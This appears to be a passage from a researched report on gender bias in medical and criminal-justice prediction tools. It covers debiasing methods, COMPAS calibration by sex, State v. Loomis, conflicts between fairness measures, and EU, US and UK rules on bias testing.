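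The improvement depends on the measure. Li and colleagues report an overall fairness gain of 80% for chest X-rays. But on their index of equal opportunity, which measures how evenly a classifier recognises disease across groups, the disparity fell only from 0.61 to 0.49, and four of the five rival methods did better. Generated images can also show plausible but incorrect anatomy, and the researchers do not consider the method ready for clinical use.

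### Changing the training or the model

Developers can keep the data the same and make mistakes about one group count for more during training. Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFair*, adjust these weights as training proceeds:

group's weight = 1 + δ × (average AUROC − group's AUROC) / τ

Here δ sets the strength of the adjustment and τ is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. A group with a below-average AUROC gets a weight above 1. The researchers tested the method on eye scans from 10,000 patients, 57% of them women, to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The table compares it with three of the other methods they tried:

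| Method | AUROC, men | AUROC, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFair | 0.881 | 0.844 | 0.037 |
| CGGM, the most accurate rival | 0.873 | 0.839 | 0.033 |
| FairVision, an earlier fairness method | 0.805 | 0.795 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer using one type of scan | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.003 |

MultiFair was more accurate than CGGM for both sexes, but its gap was slightly larger. One possible reason, judging from its formula, is that MultiFair averages the weights for women and men in proportion to their numbers in each batch of training examples, then applies that average to the whole batch. If half the batch are women, the higher weight for women and the lower weight for men cancel out. The method also penalises the gap directly, but evidently not enough to close it.

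Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one. For FairGen, physicians chose which of two images better matched a description of a patient and disease, and training moved the generator towards the chosen images. FairGen also resampled the original data and reweighted the classifier's training, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.74 does not show how much preference tuning contributed. The result comes from an image generator rather than a language model. Tuning a language model can shift gender bias in an unwanted direction. For example, successive tuning stages made OLMo 3 overrepresent women in most occupations.

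A developer can also edit a finished model's embeddings. Suppose g is a direction of length 1 along which the embeddings of female and male words differ. The edited embedding of another word, v, is:

v′ = v − (v · g)g

The product v · g measures how far the word's embedding v lies in the gender direction g, and the subtraction removes that component. According to Schaefer and Roberts, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced this method in 2016 after finding that "programmer" was more closely associated with men than with women. The method needs a classifier to decide which words should be neutral, so the classifier's mistakes can introduce new errors. A later method stored gender in separate parts of each embedding, but it was less effective against indirect associations.

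Kim and colleagues made a similar edit by subtracting sex from the embeddings of chest X-rays. The edit barely reduced accuracy, but it did not fully hide sex. The disease classifiers had also relied little on the information it removed, so there is little reason to expect it to greatly reduce missed disease.

### Closing a gap by making results worse

In the glaucoma table, the model with the smallest gap between the sexes is also the least accurate for both. A hospital that chose it for fairness would get less accurate results for women than if it had chosen MultiFair. The table compares different models, so it does not show what happens when a developer adjusts a single one.

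Levelling down means closing a gap by giving the better-served group worse results. With the invented blood marker, a cut-off of 7.8 missed 42% of ill women and 1.4% of ill men. Raising the men's cut-off to 9.8 would close the gap by making the model miss 42% of ill men too, but it would still miss as many ill women as before.

Lowering the women's cut-off to 5.8 would also close the gap, but by reducing missed disease in women to 1.4%. False alarms among healthy women would rise to 3.6%, the same rate as for men. The two changes would look equally good in a report that gave only the gap in missed disease, so developers need to publish each group's results before and after a change.

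Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn that rules requiring equal error rates can encourage levelling down. When groups differ in risk, equalising their error rates may require a model to treat some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk, which can harm members of every group.

### Fairness prompts and hidden gender

People who cannot retrain a model can change its instructions. The results so far are mixed. Step-by-step instructions removed the significant differences in the radiology test, but legal principles only reduced those in the sentencing scenarios on sexual orientation. Such prompts are easy to add, but an organisation has to include them every time and test them again whenever the model changes. Allowing a model to abstain can also prevent it from guessing a patient's sex.

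Another option is to hide the person's gender. Rozado (2026) tested this on 20 language models in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Each model chose between a woman and a man based on documents about them, then chose again with the genders swapped. When being chosen was desirable, the models picked the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. Removing the gender field reduced this only to 54.1%, probably because the names still revealed gender.

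Hiding the field removed only about a third of the excess over an even split. The scenarios mixed job promotions with loans, university admissions, child custody and medical care, so the result is not specific to health or law. In the two medical scenarios, triage and an organ transplant, the models showed no significant gender gap even before the field was hidden. When being chosen was undesirable, as with eviction or a harsher sentence, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time.

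The order of the documents mattered slightly more than gender. In the desirable scenarios, the models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time, and hiding gender cannot correct that. Rozado recommends hiding demographic details while continuing to monitor results by group, which requires keeping a record of gender while leaving it out of the model's input.

### Recidivism scores that ignore sex

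Even if hiding gender works perfectly, it can make a prediction less fair. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a recidivism score, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, can overstate women's risk if it ignores sex. These scores come from simpler statistical tools, not foundation models, but a foundation model that predicted risk without knowing sex could overstate it too.

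COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared these scores with later offences in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who scored 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and a similar difference appeared across the scale. A judge who detained everyone scoring 6 or more would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were just as risky.

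Other analyses found errors in the same direction. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports that when COMPAS misclassified women, it mostly scored them too high, and when it misclassified men, it mostly scored them too low. In *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), which covers 4,020 cases with a much lower overall reoffending rate, 16% of the women flagged as risky and 34% of the men flagged as risky reoffended.

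Another tool has the same problem as COMPAS. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises research by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp on 14,310 federal offenders, whom probation officers had assessed with a tool that omits gender. Among those with a "moderate" score, 37% of women and 52% of men were likely to reoffend. A given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white offenders, so the researchers argue against treating sex and race as equivalent in this debate.

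These figures count arrests or new charges, not crimes. In *Fairness by Gender*, part of a data science course, Downey points out that whether someone is charged also depends on witnesses, police and prosecutors. If police are more likely to charge a man than a woman for the same behaviour, some of the apparent difference in risk is a difference in enforcement. A score that uses sex would then build that difference into future decisions.

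US federal prisons use a risk assessment tool called PATTERN, which has separate scales for women and men. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had been rearrested or returned to federal custody. The scores affect how long people spend in prison, because eligible prisoners in the lower-risk groups can earn 15 days of credit instead of 10 for every 30 days of approved activities.

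PATTERN's separate scales for women and men did not remove racial bias. Both scales still overestimated the general reoffending risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

### *State v. Loomis* and the objection to scoring by sex

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process by using COMPAS in sentencing him, partly because the tool took account of gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument. It reasoned that a tool that did not distinguish between women and men would misclassify both, and that using gender to improve accuracy did not serve a discriminatory purpose. It also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on gender. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

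The court accepted this reasoning without knowing exactly how COMPAS used gender, because the developer treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed everyone in the same way, then compared each person with others of the same gender. If a tool compares people only with others of their own gender, a woman in the riskiest tenth of women gets the same top score as a man in the riskiest tenth of men, even if her risk is far lower. This kind of comparison could therefore preserve the error that the court thought using gender would correct.

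The strongest legal objection to scoring by sex is that it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Loomis did not make that claim, but he did cite *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The Court held that statistics about the drinking habits of young women and men did not justify the law. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), Starr applies the equal protection argument to risk scores based on demographic and socioeconomic characteristics, which she calls discrimination "sanitized by scientific language".

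The moral objection to using sex in risk estimates is that a man cannot change his sex and should not lose his freedom because of what other men have done. Skeem and colleagues reply that ignoring sex also burdens people for what others have done, because men's behaviour then raises women's estimated risk. They cite an argument that lower-risk women can fairly receive lower penalties as long as men's penalties remain proportionate to their own offences and records.

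That reply is more convincing for decisions about supervision or early release than for decisions about how much punishment someone deserves. Skeem and colleagues accept that risk is irrelevant to blame. The Wisconsin Supreme Court likewise barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them. It allowed judges to consider the score for other purposes, such as setting the conditions of probation, if they also had independent reasons for the sentence.

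### Why medicine often needs to know a patient's sex

Medicine also uses group statistics, but a patient usually benefits from an accurate prediction, whereas a defendant may lose their freedom because of one. Removing sex from a medical record can make a symptom or test harder to interpret. The same reading of the invented blood marker, for example, can mean that a woman is almost certainly ill but a man is almost certainly healthy.

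This is why Schaefer and Roberts kept the pronouns of patients but changed those of surgeons. Their rule is a sensible start, but it is not enough by itself. A model can use the fact that a patient is a woman to interpret her blood test correctly, or to wrongly rate her headache as less urgent. Developers can run the same cases with and without the patient's sex and check whether including it makes the answers more accurate. If it changes the advice without improving accuracy, there is a good case for hiding it.

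### Why fairness measures conflict

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to COMPAS because women and men with the same score reoffend at different rates. Another common test of fairness is whether a tool makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups. When women and men have different overall reoffending rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot pass both tests.

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women will reoffend. For each sex, a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not:

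| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend and flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Will not reoffend but flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of flagged people who will reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much weaker evidence against a woman than against a man. For a flag to be equally reliable for both sexes, the tool could wrongly flag only four of the 80 women who will not reoffend, while still finding 16 of the 20 who will. The false positive rate would then be 5% for women and 20% for men.

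The general relationship is:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that will reoffend, and v is the share of flagged people who will. If v and the false negative rate are the same for women and men but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a related proof by Kleinberg and colleagues for calibrated scores, which also holds except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

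Real data from COMPAS illustrate the conflict. Downey analysed 7,214 defendants from Broward County, 19% of them women. The table compares the usual cut-off with separate cut-offs of about 6.8 for women and 3.4 for men, which Downey chose to make predictions equally reliable for both. COMPAS scores are whole numbers, so a court could not apply these estimated cut-offs exactly.

| | Women, same cut-off | Men, same cut-off | Women, separate cut-offs | Men, separate cut-offs |
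|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who were charged again | 51% | 64% | about 61% | about 61% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% | 9% | 39% |
| False negative rate | 39% | 37% | 74% | 31% |

With the same cut-off for women and men, the error rates are nearly equal, but a flag indicates a different risk of being charged again for each group. Separate cut-offs correct this but make the error rates very unequal. Far fewer women who would not be charged again are flagged, but the tool misses three quarters of the women who would be, and more men are wrongly flagged.

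*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) reports that COMPAS scores were well calibrated for Black and white defendants. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people high-risk, according to figures from the news organisation ProPublica quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). COMPAS therefore looks fair by sex but unfair by race if the test is equal error rates, and the reverse if the test is calibration.

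Corbett-Davies and Goel would resolve the conflict by estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex if it helps, and applying the same risk threshold to everyone. In their simplest model, a court should detain a person if:

probability of reoffending ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the risk threshold for detention is 50%. Women and men with the same risk would get the same decision, though the groups' error rates would probably differ. This rule is reasonable if the risk estimates are accurate and mistakes harm everyone equally. It is less convincing if the data reflect unequal policing, or if detention does more harm to some people, such as parents with sole care of young children.

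*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a partial solution to this conflict. It adjusts COMPAS so that the numerical scores are calibrated for each race while the labels "high risk" and "low risk" have equal error rates across races. The same approach could be tried for sex. But if women still reoffended less often than men, women labeled "high risk" would reoffend less often than men with the same label, so a judge who read only the label would still overestimate women's risk relative to men's.

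## Legal duties on training data and bias testing

No major law specifies which of these fairness measures a developer should use. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the source of the problem, because Article 10 requires developers of some systems to check their data for bias. Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The main American rule covers how hospitals use decision tools, and Britain relies largely on a general equality duty on public bodies.

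### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, usually the companies that develop them. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when a model's text ends up in new training data.

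The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data need not include equal numbers of women and men. A tool for patients with abdominal aortic aneurysm could use mostly male data and still represent the people it is for.

Representative data can still contain too few women for a useful test. Suppose a provider tests a tool on 200 ill patients, 40 of them women, and the tool misses the illness in eight of the women. The estimated false negative rate for women is 20%, but the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The provider would need more women in the test data to examine bias properly, and Article 10 lets it combine several datasets to meet the standard.

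Article 10 also addresses unreliable labels. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, which should include any assumption that a recorded diagnosis is equally reliable for both sexes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble that explicitly extends the quality standard to labels. But the article sets no maximum gap in error between groups and doesn't specify how to measure error, so a provider could choose a measure, such as AUROC, that can hide missed disease in women.

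### Which systems are high-risk, and when the duties start

Medical software is high-risk if it is covered by EU medical device law and that law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including several in policing and the courts:

| Use | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
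| Triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
| Identifying people at a distance by their faces, including later searches of recorded images | 2 December 2027 |
| Police assessments of evidence or of a person's risk of offending | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a court to interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case | 2 December 2027 |

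A face search like the one British police use would therefore normally be high-risk in the EU. A chatbot that advises parents who are separating would not fall into the judicial category, because no court is using it. An Annex III system can also be exempt from high-risk status if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The provider must document why it considers the system exempt.

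The dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. It delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the duties for medical devices by a year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider can keep selling a model of system without meeting the new duties if it was lawfully on the market before the relevant date and its design does not change significantly. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An X-ray product that private clinics bought in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 10 for years.

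Medical devices could have received a broader exemption. Cuatrecasas reports that the European Parliament wanted product safety laws to take over most of the Act's direct role for regulated products, but the final text made this change only for machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, still allows the Commission to limit particular duties for medical devices where device law already gives equivalent protection.

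### Using sensitive data to find bias

A developer cannot compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to each group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses the resulting conflict between data protection law and non-discrimination law.

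Sex is not a special category of data, so comparing only women with men avoids the strictest rules. But comparing Black women with white women uses data on ethnicity, and almost any test on real patient records uses health data. Measuring many of the gaps described in earlier sections therefore requires a specific legal ground for using sensitive data.

The original Act provided such a ground in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. A foundation model developer or a hospital can now rely on Article 4a, and providers of high-risk systems can use it before their Article 10 duties begin.

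The Commission had proposed allowing this processing where it was "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that it remain strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reports, and the Council and Parliament restored the stricter wording. The conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* are demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
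- The organisation limits reuse of the data, controls access and keeps other parties from accessing it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

These safeguards protect patients but could hinder good testing. An independent laboratory may count as another party, and a company that has deleted its test data cannot repeat the same test after an upgrade. Article 4a creates no duty to test systems outside the high-risk category. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* cautions that access to sensitive data does not guarantee that a developer can build a non-discriminatory system.

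### What foundation model developers must publish

The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. Article 53 requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", and the Commission's template focuses on sources, such as large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Developers do not have to give the gender composition of the data in the summary.

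Regulators can obtain more, because developers must keep technical documentation for them that covers the data's main characteristics and any methods for detecting identifiable biases. A company that adapts the model is entitled to a shorter description of the data's type, origin and curation. The company could therefore be responsible for bias in a high-risk product without being able to examine the pre-training data that may have caused it. It would have to rely mainly on testing the finished system.

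### The American rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on sex, race, age and other characteristics in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use sex or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule also covers non-automated tools, such as triage flowcharts (Crowell, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*).

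This rule regulates the hospital's use of a tool, whereas Article 10 regulates the developer's data. The rule's duty to identify risky tools may not clearly cover image models, because a model that reads chest X-rays, for example, can detect a patient's sex without receiving it as a separate input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to these models.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Hospitals must therefore still address unequal treatment of women and men, but the rule no longer protects transgender patients in the same way.

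The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software to regulate as a device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A model that analyses chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. Software that gives treatment recommendations directly to patients also remains a device, although the FDA does not enforce its requirements for every low-risk product.

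The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by describing the development data in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they represent the clinic's own patients, for example in sex and ethnicity. It also recommends reporting validation results and identifying groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. These recommendations are not binding, so developers can satisfy the criterion in other ways.

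### Britain's equality duty

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. It covers sex, race, age and sexual orientation, among other characteristics, and applies to councils, police forces and NHS bodies. The duty concerns how an authority makes decisions and does not guarantee equal results, though other parts of the Act prohibit discrimination itself.

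In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this duty to police use of live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. The court found no proof that the software was biased, but held that the force had breached the duty because it had never checked, directly or through an independent test, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force. An authority can therefore breach the duty by failing to investigate, even if nobody has shown that the tool treats women worse.

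Specific rules for medical AI may follow. In October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Later that month, Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, wrote in *One size fits no one* (2026) that women's health could be a "defining test" for medical AI. She argues that the evidence behind care has long reflected women's symptoms and outcomes poorly, and that AI could either improve this or perpetuate it. She calls for safety, transparency and patients' views to shape AI from the start, but her statement creates no legal duty.

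### One note-summarising tool under each rule

Suppose a company adapts another developer's foundation model to summarise patients' notes for hospital doctors, and nobody has checked whether the model understates women's illnesses, as Gemma did with English care records.

| Rule | Would it apply? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Only if the tool is high-risk, for instance because it also ranks emergency patients | The company examines its data for bias and acts on what it finds |
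| AI Act, Article 4a | Yes | Nothing, but it permits strictly necessary use of sensitive data for testing |
| Section 1557 | Yes, if a federally funded US hospital uses it for patient care | The hospital makes reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination |
| FDA guidance | Probably as non-device software, if doctors have time to check the notes | No FDA clearance, but a recommended description of the data and test results |
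| UK equality duty | Yes, if an NHS hospital uses it | The hospital considers the effects on women and men before buying the tool and while using it |

A small change to the tool could make it a device. The FDA guidance lists patient summaries for professionals as an example of non-device software, but a version that also read the patient's X-rays or raised an alarm for sepsis would be a device.

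Checking the company's data might not reveal the problem Rickman found. Its test set could contain equal numbers of women and men, all with accurate notes, and the model could still leave out more of the women's conditions. A gender-swap test would check for this more directly. It might not need real records, since Rickman got similar results with synthetic notes. The company would then find it hard to argue under Article 4a that real health data were strictly necessary for this test.

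### Are the rules too vague or too costly?

The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance*, a guide to complying with the Act, notes that Article 10 lists some practices but does not fully define data governance. Companies must also guess how much testing is enough, because the article uses words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate". Two providers could choose different error measures, reach opposite conclusions about similar products and both believe they had complied.

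A fixed quota would be clearer than a flexible rule, but it would often be the wrong requirement. Changing the share of women in the training data had little effect on some chest X-ray models, so a law requiring half the images to come from women could be expensive without reducing missed disease. A flexible rule lets a provider spend the money on better labels or separate cut-offs for women and men instead. Such a rule should still specify how to measure error. Technical standards could require providers to report missed disease and false alarms for each sex at the cut-off they recommend.

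Those standards are late. The Omnibus says this delay, along with slow progress in setting up national oversight, has made complying with the Act a heavier burden than expected. In response, EU legislators postponed the duties and simplified some requirements for smaller companies. They say these changes do not reduce protection, but patients assessed with a biased tool before the new dates do not get the protection Article 10 would have provided.

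A supplier could repeat Rickman's comparison cheaply. It costs much more to find enough ill women from several ethnic groups whose diagnoses do not depend on the original reports. Hospitals could share that cost by testing a product together, provided the supplier tells them when the underlying model changes.
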